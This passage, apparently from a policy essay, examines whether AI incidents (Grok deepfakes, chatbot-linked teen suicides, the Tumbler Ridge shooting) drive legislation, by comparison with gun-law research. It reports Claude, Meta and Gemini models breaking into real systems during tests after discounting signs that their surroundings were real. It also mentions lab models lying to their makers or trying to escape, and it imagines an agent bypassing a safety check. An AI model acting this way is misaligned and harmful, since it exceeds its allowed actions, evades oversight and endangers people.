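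A much larger episode followed in January 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of women and children. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6,700 images an hour at the peak. The US Senate passed a bill that month to let victims sue, but it had already passed a version in 2024. In Canada, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* cited the Grok images and the Tumbler Ridge shooting as grounds for regulating chatbots.

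Sexual deepfakes may prompt calls for legislation more readily than most other AI incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI. Incidents with no known developer or operator, most of which involved deepfakes, showed signs of the greatest demand for a response and for legislation. Many incidents in which one large technology company both built and ran the system drew few or no formal responses. One possible reason for this difference is that victims who cannot identify anyone to sue or complain to can turn only to legislators. The database contains only what journalists covered and volunteers submitted, so it can't show how common each pattern is.

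### Deaths of young chatbot users

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself in April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. Other families have brought similar cases.

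Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued, and Garcia campaigned for it. The Raine family's lawsuit became public about two weeks before the final votes. Only a handful of legislators from either party voted against the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, signed it on 13 October 2025. Companies that offer companion chatbots must now have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also make clear that the chatbot is not human where users might think otherwise, and every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. New York had already adopted similar but narrower rules in its May 2025 budget.

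Padilla had dropped a requirement for outside audits before the bill passed. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill the same day he signed Padilla's. The stricter bill would, among other things, have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. Newsom objected that it might amount to banning minors from using chatbots at all. Both bills drew on the same deaths and went through the same Democratic legislature in the same year, so the deaths don't explain why only the milder one became law.

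The lawsuits may have changed companies' behaviour as much as the statutes did. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, before SB 243 took effect. In January 2026, it and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

Australia has gone further than California, though no single notorious death prompted it. Here too, lawmakers added the chatbot rule to a bill that was already moving. The House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority, passed the online safety bill with this late amendment on 28 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), the amendment would require platforms to ban chatbot conduct that simulates emotional intimacy and encourages a child to depend on the chatbot instead of human relationships. The prime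 minister, Anthony Albanese, had just described stories of people calling a chatbot their best friend as a "huge wake up call". The conservative opposition said it would vote against the bill, and the bill's prospects in the Senate were unclear.

### Tumbler Ridge

The Tumbler Ridge shooting was both an AI incident and a mass shooting. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in this small British Columbia town killed her mother and stepbrother, then six people at the secondary school, and then herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) reports that 27 people were wounded.

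She had talked to ChatGPT about gun violence the year before. According to Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the conversations in June 2025 and the company suspended her account. Some employees wanted to alert the Canadian police, but OpenAI decided that the messages lacked the signs of "credible and imminent planning" that its policy required. She kept using ChatGPT through other accounts. OpenAI contacted the police only after the attack, and no Canadian law had required it to do so earlier.

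American law is not much clearer. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who has good reason to think a patient is a serious danger to a particular person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (Lior, 2026) considers whether the same duty should apply to AI companies. Companies are less bound by confidentiality than therapists, which makes a duty to warn easier to justify. But they have hundreds of millions of users, so even a low error rate would lead them to report many harmless people to the police, and a company might monitor less to avoid learning anything it would have to act on. Lior favours a narrow duty that begins once a system has flagged a user and a person has reviewed the case, as had happened at OpenAI in June 2025.

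The federal government first responded by threatening OpenAI. After ministers met the company's representatives in late February, the justice minister, Sean Fraser, said that if changes were not "forthcoming very quickly", the government would make them, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site. OpenAI then loosened its criteria for contacting the police and said that under the new criteria it would have reported the shooter's conversations. Those changes came within weeks, far faster than any law could have, but OpenAI is free to reverse them. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town.

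The Liberal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June, four months after the shooting. Its best-known provision would stop under-16s from having accounts on certain social media services unless the service wins an exemption. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* also describes a duty for chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content. If a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt others, the company would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to human help. A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, could impose fines. The government chose not to ban children from chatbots. The Canadian Press' *Ottawa moves to ban kids under 16 from social media* (2026) reports that the minister in charge, Marc Miller, said chatbots can be very damaging to children but also have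 a role in education.

Much of C-34 was ready before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. According to BIV, a Vancouver business paper, an online harms bill from 2024 had already proposed a Digital Safety Commission, but the bill lapsed when Parliament closed before an election. That bill dealt with social media. In *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, the blogger arcanistzed points out that C-34 adds a separate set of rules for chatbots, and attributes them largely to Tumbler Ridge. Officials had a bill at hand and the shooting gave them a reason to widen it, a pattern Kingdon would recognise.

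Yet the provision that most directly addresses what went wrong is among the weakest. Companies would have to disclose their criteria for notifying the police, a requirement that JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) calls a direct response to the shooting. The bill would not require them to notify anyone, and the new commission would only issue guidelines on when they should. British Columbia had asked for a legal requirement to notify the police, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained the day after the bill appeared that it lacked one, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

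The province also acted on its own. In April Sharma said that British Columbia would regulate chatbots itself, as Manitoba planned to, if the federal government did not protect children, according to CFJC Today (2026). In July the province hired lawyers to pursue OpenAI, and on 21 September Sharma announced that it had sued the company in California. The province wants money for the town, including for a new school. OpenAI refused to give it the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026). Several victims' families are suing separately in a US federal court. A court victory would bind OpenAI and could warn other companies, but it would not by itself create the reporting duty that the province wants.

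Later that week, after press reports about the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, Sharma asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). On 29 September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant C-34 or a new bill (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

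C-34 has advanced since then. The House of Commons debated it over three days in October and sent it to the heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. On 5 December one day of testimony remained, and the committee would probably turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The Liberals have a majority and can pass the bill when they choose. Miller cited Tumbler Ridge in testimony to the committee nearly ten months after the attack. New details had also kept the case in the news. In November Sharma called another report on the shooter's chats "deeply disturbing", according to The Canadian Press' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026).

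Most of the opposition concerns parts of the bill other than the chatbot rules. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026), a law professor's critique, focuses on the age limit, which would force millions of adults to prove their age. Conservatives also object to the bill's definition of hate content. By putting the chatbot rules in a broad bill, the government got them into Parliament quickly but also tied them to these disputes. A Conservative MP told the House that, by the government's estimates, appointing the regulator and writing regulations would take 12 to 18 months or more after the bill passes. If C-34 passes early in 2027, some of its chatbot rules may not take effect until 2028, two years after the shooting.

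### Models that broke into real systems

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Unlike the earlier cases, these raised the worry that an AI system had escaped its developer's control. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on with their tasks. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by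 Google's AI* (2026).

On 29 September, the day of Carney's promise, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that on 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments resemble what a law might require, but a company that missed a deadline would be breaking a promise to the president rather than a law.

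The accord came 20 days after Anthropic's last disclosure, so a connection is plausible. But in those weeks a researcher, Jacob Coxon, also resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, and public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Trump dismissed the fear that AI would destroy humanity as a "hoax" on 14 September, after all four of Anthropic's disclosures, so if anything changed his approach, it was probably not the break-ins alone. The accord also does not look like a first step towards legislation, since in November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

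### State laws that came first

Three states have binding laws on the most advanced AI models, all passed by their legislatures before Anthropic first disclosed the break-ins on 30 July 2026. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Democrats controlled all three states.

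California, New York and Illinois all require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks. California also requires them to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and New York within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls this a first for a state.

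None of these laws followed a catastrophe. California's grew out of a broader bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024, and its supporters mainly cited harms that AI might cause in the future. The strictest American rules on catastrophic AI risk came before the incidents that most resemble a warning shot. This shows that a state can legislate without a warning shot, though warning shots may still be useful.

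SB 53 might not have required Anthropic to report the break-ins. Gomez and colleagues tested rules for reporting AI incidents against ten cases, most of them real, and argue that California's law would miss many serious ones. The law sets its thresholds at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property losses. Theft of a model's weights, the files that contain the trained system, counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Gomez and colleagues found one trigger that does not depend on confirmed harm, a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, so that trigger probably does not apply to them.

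The 50-person threshold is high compared with the incidents that have prompted governments to act. Tumbler Ridge, with 35 people killed or wounded, would fall below it, regardless of ChatGPT's role. The law also considers each incident separately, so thousands of sexual images, or many users in distress, might never add up to a reportable incident.

### Attempts to stop states regulating AI

The closest AI counterpart to a law that loosens gun rules is the federal attempt to block state AI laws. In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz promoted a version in the Senate, but senators removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, after Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, abandoned a compromise and argued that Congress should not block state laws before it had protected children online. An attempt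 to attach a similar ban to that year's defence bill also failed.

Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025. It set up a Justice Department group to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers burdensome, and directed officials to draft a federal law that would override state ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York and Illinois are still preparing to enforce theirs.

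These efforts differ from loosening gun laws in how their supporters defend them. Legislators who armed teachers after a school shooting said armed staff would stop the next attack. Supporters of the ban on state AI laws argued mainly that fifty sets of rules would put American companies at a disadvantage against China. They did not present the ban as a response to any AI incident, and no incident seems to have prompted it.

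Incidents may instead have reduced the range of state laws that Congress and the president were willing to override. The executive order directs officials to draft a federal override but exempts child safety laws from it, and Blackburn's objection was also about children. By then the public had heard about the deepfakes at schools and the deaths of teenage chatbot users. But politicians in both parties were worried about children and social media long before chatbots, so the order might have exempted child safety laws even without these incidents.

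### Without a comparison group

Luca and colleagues could compare states that had a shooting with states that did not. Richards and colleagues count AI incidents and the reactions to them, not bills, so their work does not allow a similar comparison for AI. It does give some idea of how unusual the cases described here are. Of the 962 incidents in the database, 48 had an official response from a company or other body responsible for the system, and even a short public statement could qualify. An account based on the famous incidents will therefore make a legal response look more common than it is.

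A study like Luca and colleagues' would also be harder to do for AI, because the harm often happens in one state and the law is passed in another. Sewell Setzer lived in Florida, but the first laws on companion chatbots came from New York and California. A difference-in-differences analysis would treat Florida as the affected state and the other two as the comparison group, and might show that his death had reduced regulation.

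A few cases can still settle some narrower questions. The order of events shows that the break-ins did not cause SB 53 and that the Raine lawsuit did not cause a bill that Padilla had introduced seven months earlier. A single clear case can also disprove a claim that something never happens. The Take It Down Act shows that a Republican Congress has been willing to restrict technology companies at least once, but it is weak evidence about whether Congress would restrict the development of powerful AI models, which would cost the companies far more.

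These cases cannot show how often an incident leads to a law or how much it speeds one up. Four of the five main responses built on existing law or on a bill or inquiry that predated the incident, and each might have happened anyway, but later or in a weaker form. The effect of the fake Biden call is the easiest to judge, because the commission was already looking at AI robocalls and acted 18 days after getting this notorious example. The best evidence that Tumbler Ridge had an effect would be Parliament turning the guidelines on notifying the police into a duty when it amends C-34 in the new year, since neither the 2024 bill nor the government's own draft contained such a duty.

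## Whether the gun findings carry over to AI

Because there have been few AI incidents, people who argue about warning shots have relied on a handful of famous precedents, above all the COVID-19 pandemic. Lawmaking after mass shootings has been measured better, but it is a useful precedent only if the factors that shaped it also shape AI politics.

### COVID-19 and other precedents

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superintelligent AI would kill everyone, doubt that a warning shot would prevent this. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, points to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Biosecurity experts had worried for years that such a virus might escape. Then COVID-19 killed millions of people, and scientists could not rule out that it had started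 with a laboratory leak. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a small chance that it had should have been enough to ban the riskiest research. By August 2025 the US government seemed inclined to stop funding such research, but countries were barely coordinating.

A ban on gain-of-function research would have ended a small number of scientists' projects, while strict limits on advanced AI would cost some of the world's richest companies a great deal of money. If governments could not impose the research ban after a disaster on that scale, it is hard to see why they would impose the AI limits after a smaller one.

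Others who worry about AI reply that COVID-19 is a single example, and that governments can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. In the late 1990s, governments and companies spent heavily on fixing the Y2K bug, which threatened to make computers misread the year 2000.

Neither example helps the case for warning shots much. The Y2K repairs had a fixed deadline and came before any disaster, so they show that governments sometimes act on a forecast. The response to 11 September was forceful, but as Yudkowsky and Soares note, it included toppling the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks. Some American officials had already wanted to do that. Yudkowsky and Soares think politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to pass a ban on superintelligence, if enough people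 in government wanted the ban beforehand. Tennessee's legislature likewise responded to the Nashville shooting with a bill that a member had filed before the shooting.

A shock can also speed up the technology that frightened people. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, many Americans feared that Soviet rockets would soon carry nuclear warheads. Within a year Congress had passed a law that put large sums into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. An AI incident that looked like proof of a rival's strength could speed up AI development in the same way.

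The argument includes all of these precedents because they are famous, and the list of cases from Port Arthur to Nashville has the same weakness. The gun studies at least include the shootings that hardly anyone remembers.

### What an incident would need

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think people who hope for a warning shot overlook that the public has to understand an event before it can react. They say an incident works as a warning only if people already knew that what it reveals would confirm that AI is dangerous, they recognise it quickly, and it is clear what to do next.

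Suppose an AI system that runs equipment in intensive care units kills several thousand patients. One hospital might blame a power failure and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story. Most of the work for campaigners who want AI regulation is therefore to teach people, before an incident, what to look for.

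Researchers who want to halt work on superintelligence have drawn up a longer checklist. They ask whether the event is likely to happen, and early enough to leave time for a response. They also ask whether it would be vivid, sudden and surprising, whether people would blame AI for it and become hostile to further AI development, and whether somebody would have a suitable policy ready.

An AI-assisted pandemic would be sudden and terrifying, but it would be hard to blame on AI and unlikely to make people hostile to the technology. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. Finding out whether a chatbot had helped to design a virus would be harder, and might depend on records that the AI company had deleted or did not want to share. Doctors would also be using AI to look for treatments. A cyberattack that cut off power or fuel would be easier to blame on AI, but many people would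 conclude that the country needed better AI to defend itself.

Calling for more defensive AI after an incident would be like calling for armed teachers after a shooting. Unlike the federal attempt to override state AI laws, defensive AI would respond directly to the incident. In 2025, after disclosing that attackers had used its Claude models in a hacking campaign, Anthropic argued that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also made it crucial for defence. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that after an AI-made bioweapon, the companies would ask for freedom to rush ahead with AI for pandemic defence. Legislators who agreed would see granting that freedom as a response to the attack, much as sponsors of looser gun laws see those laws as a response to shootings.

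Mass shootings meet most of the conditions on the longer checklist. They happen every year, they are sudden and horrifying, nobody doubts that the killer used a gun, and both sides have bills ready. Yet Luca and colleagues could not detect an increase in laws tightening gun control after the average mass shooting. One possible reason is that most shootings no longer surprise anybody. Another is that, as the surveys show, they make few people more hostile to guns. The checklist also leaves out who holds power, which predicts the direction of a gun law better than anything about the shooting, except possibly a very high death toll.

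People who want to prepare for a warning shot suggest drafting bills now, getting to know officials before they need them, and saving their credibility for when people are listening. Some also want governments and companies to commit in advance to what they would do after a given kind of event, so that nobody can explain it away afterwards. In the gun cases, a ready bill was nearly always necessary for a stricter law, but far from sufficient. People who have staked a lot on a warning shot may exaggerate ambiguous evidence or even stage a warning shot themselves, as Steve Kramer said he had done with the fake Biden call.

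### Money and organised groups

The NRA had decades to build its membership, while the AI industry's main political network, Leading the Future, dates from August 2025. The network is a group of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections.

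Leading the Future wants light regulation and national AI rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic has also given to a linked non-profit, on condition that the money does not go towards elections, and *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026) puts that gift at $20 million.

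The two sides in AI politics are more evenly matched in spending than those in gun politics, where gun control groups spent very little until 2014. By June 2026, groups that favour AI safety rules had spent nearly $28 million, against $22 million from groups that favour lighter regulation (Fortune, 2026). However, much of the safety side's strength comes from one AI company, Anthropic, as if a large gunmaker were funding the gun control movement. That support could disappear if Anthropic's interests or leaders changed. Neither side has a membership comparable to the NRA's.

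Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary in June. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and Arizona Capitol Times (2026) counts nearly $19 million in support from three AI groups. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also wanted regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. If the spending against Bores was meant to deter other legislators from AI bills, the result was therefore ambiguous.

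After that, the industry's network grew more cautious. Sledge calculates that, as of late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where money buys goodwill with candidates who would win anyway. After a school shooting, by contrast, gun groups put their extra money into the closest districts.

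Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, its largest spending on a competitive race. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The day after the election, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve decided competitive races in which cryptocurrency or AI groups had spent money. The side they backed had lost nine. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, backed losing Republicans in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas.

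Groups that favour regulation had mixed results. Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who lost his seat, but a Republican it had supported in an Alabama primary lost in November. In North Carolina, the Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger AI rules, spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout, who also lost. Leading the Future had helped her in the primary.

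These results are weak evidence about whether AI money works. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress, so a group that backed Republicans in close races was likely to lose most of them whatever it spent. The cryptocurrency industry also supplied most of the money in White's list, including more than $64 million in Ohio. Legislators may still conclude that AI money doesn't work, and an industry can deter them only if they fear its money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

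Voters' decisions on data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, may matter more. On the same day, they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reports. Gun control campaigners spent decades without a large group of voters who would turn out over their issue, and opponents of AI may already have one. But these votes were about particular buildings, and residents worry about issues like energy prices, so a vote against a data centre doesn't necessarily show concern about how AI companies test their models.

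Nobody has yet measured whether AI incidents lead to counter-mobilisation by the industry. The AI network Leading the Future formed while states were debating AI bills, and it campaigned against Bores in response to a law. It ended the election with just over $20 million. The extra pro-gun money that Baldwin and colleagues traced to school shootings may have amounted to only hundreds of thousands of dollars over 25 years, so the network could spend many times that in a single race. If it does react to incidents, researchers could look for the reaction in the districts of legislators who sponsor AI bills soon after one. According to Arizona Capitol Times, the network has concentrated on candidates for Congress, although states have written most of the binding AI rules.

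### Which party owns AI

Neither party owns AI the way Luca and colleagues think Republicans owned guns. In *Poll*, Smith (2026) reports an NBC News survey in which both parties scored lower on AI than on any other issue. The pollster called the issue "up for grabs". Fox News (2026) found a small Democratic lead that was within the margin of error. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* found a two-point Republican lead, while an AP-NORC poll reported in Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found a two-point Democratic lead.

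| Poll | Reported by | Trust Democrats more on AI | Trust Republicans more | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, March 2026 | Smith | 19% | 20% | 33% |
| Fox News, April 2026 | Fox News | 51% | 46% | Not given |
| Navigator, no date given | Navigator Research | 23% | 25% | Over half, including "don't know" |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Labow | 23% | 21% | 39% |

Fox's figures look different because nearly everyone in its survey picked a party. When people can say "neither", that is the most popular answer.

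Voters in both parties are nervous about AI. In the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% said too slowly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and that 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in the NBC News survey, 57% of voters thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits and 34% thought the opposite.

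A Republican legislator who voted for stricter AI rules would therefore agree with many of the party's voters. Many Republican voters also supported background checks, but most Republicans in Congress still opposed them. So far, though, there is no sign of a bloc of voters who would punish a politician for restricting AI companies, as committed defenders of gun rights do over gun control. The pressure against AI rules comes from donors and the president.

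On this evidence, issue ownership gives no reason to expect Republican legislatures to loosen AI rules after an incident, and no special reason to expect Democratic ones to tighten them. The laws that have followed AI incidents are consistent with this, since Republican New Hampshire and Democratic California both added rules.

Republicans' and Democrats' views on AI may not stay similar. In the Harris Poll reported by Axios (2026) in May, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year. Axios suggested that Trump's embrace of AI might be reassuring some Republicans. In June, according to Pew Research Center (2026), 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Democrats put more weight on limiting environmental harm.

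Voters could come to trust Republicans to beat China and Democrats to protect workers and the environment. A disaster that looked like a foreign attack would then favour Republican remedies, while one that looked like corporate carelessness would favour Democratic ones. Voters' views on guns hardened along party lines over decades. If views on AI follow the same course, the public might be less divided by party after an incident in 2027 than after one in 2035.

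### Getting used to incidents

The El Paso and Dayton shootings made people care more about guns, but the Odessa shooting four weeks later did not. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same pattern with AI. They recall people saying that the world would take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. AI models have since done both in laboratory tests, and the response was "a collective shrug". Each new attempt goes only a little further than the last, so it never quite becomes news.

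The events of summer 2026 count partly against this prediction. By then the public had heard years of stories about misbehaving chatbots, yet the break-ins at real companies and the resignation that followed still brought a surge of attention and a White House accord. It is unclear how much the break-ins contributed, and a fifth or sixth disclosure of the same kind might attract much less notice. Researchers could test the prediction by measuring how much television time successive incidents receive, as Luca and colleagues did with shootings. In their data, coverage also rose with the number of deaths, and the break-ins killed nobody.

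Concern about AI could rise over the years even if people lost interest in each incident sooner than the last, much as newspaper letters about guns grew more numerous over the decades.

An AI incident can also stay in the news longer than a shooting, because many of the facts come out later. A shooting is over in minutes, and the police usually describe it within days. The Tumbler Ridge killer's conversations with ChatGPT were still in the news nine months after the attack, and new messages come out as lawsuits over teenage suicides proceed. Longer coverage could help a legislature that does not meet until months after the event. But AI companies often know about an incident long before anyone else. Anthropic chose when to disclose its break-ins, whereas nobody can choose when a shooting becomes public. A company that wanted a muted response could disclose an incident in the week of an election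 or a war.

### Other differences between guns and AI

Every state had many gun laws before the shootings that researchers studied, so a legislature could always find a rule to relax. Most states have few rules on advanced AI, so loosening is less likely after an incident. The exceptions are California, New York and Illinois, which have new laws. A legislature starting from nothing also has to settle basic questions, such as which companies a law covers, though copying the three existing laws makes this easier.

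AI companies can use the arguments about free speech and platform liability that succeeded against California's laws on election deepfakes, though they cannot appeal to a constitutional right as old and as widely cherished as the right to bear arms. Courts may therefore delay a new AI law much as they delayed Oregon's gun measure, but the companies will have less public support when they sue. Congress could also override state AI laws.

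Gun laws affect tens of millions of owners, most of whom have done nothing wrong, while rules on developing advanced AI affect a few large companies. A legislator can therefore vote for AI rules without angering many constituents. These few companies can also change their own rules quickly, as OpenAI did after Tumbler Ridge, which may remove the pressure for a law. And because each company has a lot at stake, it has reason to keep lobbying year-round, long after others have lost interest.

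A standard objection to AI rules, and one that Trump makes, is that they would help China. Gun politics has no comparable argument. The objection is weaker with the public than with the White House. Fortune reports that slightly under half of adults in the AP-NORC poll thought competing with China was a highly important aim of AI policy, far fewer than wanted human control. An incident could still strengthen the objection if a Chinese system caused the harm, or if the harm revealed that Chinese AI was further ahead than Americans had thought.

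The cause of an AI incident is also easier to dispute than the cause of a shooting. People argue about whether the gun law, the killer's mental health or an unlocked door was to blame for a shooting, but they agree that someone fired a gun. After an AI incident, they may argue about whether AI had anything to do with it. OpenAI can say that a troubled teenager had other reasons for suicide, and a hospital can blame its software supplier. The break-ins were unusual because the company responsible had the records and published its own account.

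### Why the 15% figure does not transfer

A mass shooting increases the number of gun bills in a state by 15%, but for several reasons that figure can't be used to predict how much a serious AI incident would increase the number of AI bills.

The 15% increase in gun bills is relative to a fairly stable baseline, because legislators had been introducing them at a broadly similar rate for decades. AI is a new subject, and interest in it is growing quickly. Suppose a state's legislators introduced 20 AI bills this year and would have introduced 40 next year without an incident. If an incident added 15%, they would introduce 46. A forecaster who applied 15% to this year's figure would predict 23, and an analyst who only compared the two years would conclude that the incident had raised the number by 130%.

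The 15% also leaves out any reaction that the states share. That could be most of the response to a serious AI incident, which would be national news and might involve a product that people in every state use. Suppose the incident increased AI bills by 60% in the state where people died and by 50% everywhere else. Difference-in-differences would give:

1.6 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.07, or an increase of 7%.

The true effect in the state where people died would be about nine times as large.

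There will also be too few incidents for a precise estimate. The gun study had about 156 state-years with a shooting, and its estimate for bills (0.143 on the logarithmic scale) still had a standard error of 0.069. Standard errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of cases. With ten incidents instead of 156, and AI bills that varied as much as gun bills, the standard error would be about:

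0.069 × √(156 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.27.

The 95% confidence interval around the same estimate would range from a decrease of about a third to an increase of nearly 100%. Even if AI incidents had the same effect as shootings, researchers could not detect it for many years.

Two of the less exact findings are more likely to carry over to AI. Events lead to new bills more readily than to new laws, because any member can introduce a bill. And the laws passed soon after an event are mostly ones that somebody had already drafted and that the people in power already liked. Neither finding is specific to guns, and both describe the AI responses so far fairly well. The doubling of loosening laws under Republicans is unlikely to carry over, because it seems to depend on issue ownership and a long-standing gun code, both of which AI lacks.

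### A forecast

Suppose an AI agent that manages drug orders for a chain of hospitals bypasses a safety check in October 2027, and twenty patients in one state die. Within a week, the developer's records show what happened. This is a favourable case for a warning shot. The death toll is well above ten, the number at which shootings were followed by more laws tightening gun control. The cause is clear, and many legislatures will open about three months later, in January.

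The chances in the table are rough judgements based on the gun findings and the AI cases, not on a statistical model. They cover the period to the end of 2028.

| Where | What to expect | Rough chance | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic-led state | A binding law on AI developers or hospital AI, adapted from an existing law or bill | 75% | No such law, or a law with no earlier draft |
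| Republican-led state | A binding but narrow law, on AI in hospitals or on who pays for the harm | 50% | A law that shields developers or relaxes AI rules, which sponsors defend as the answer to the deaths |
| Congress | Hearings and many bills, but no binding general law on AI developers | 85% | The president signs such a law |

The Democratic-led state gets the highest figure because three such states passed laws on advanced AI with no disaster to prompt them, so legislators there are already inclined to act and have a text to copy. For the same reason, a new law there would be weak evidence that the deaths mattered. Similar laws passed in other Democratic-led states in the same session wouldn't settle the question, because the incident could have influenced all of those states or they could have acted anyway. The law's wording would be better evidence. A provision aimed at the specific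 failure, such as a duty to let a nurse overrule the system, would be hard to explain without the deaths.

In the Republican-led state, legislators would most likely treat the incident as a patient safety problem and pass a law on that basis, which lets them act without appearing to join a campaign against AI. A broad law on developers has perhaps a 15% chance, because it would put the state at odds with a Republican president. A law relaxing AI rules in response to the deaths has perhaps a 5% chance. If several Republican legislatures passed such laws, the central finding of the gun research would carry over to AI, and the argument from issue ownership would be wrong. Funding for defensive AI would be weaker evidence of the same thing, though it makes more sense as a response to a cyberattack than to a hospital error.

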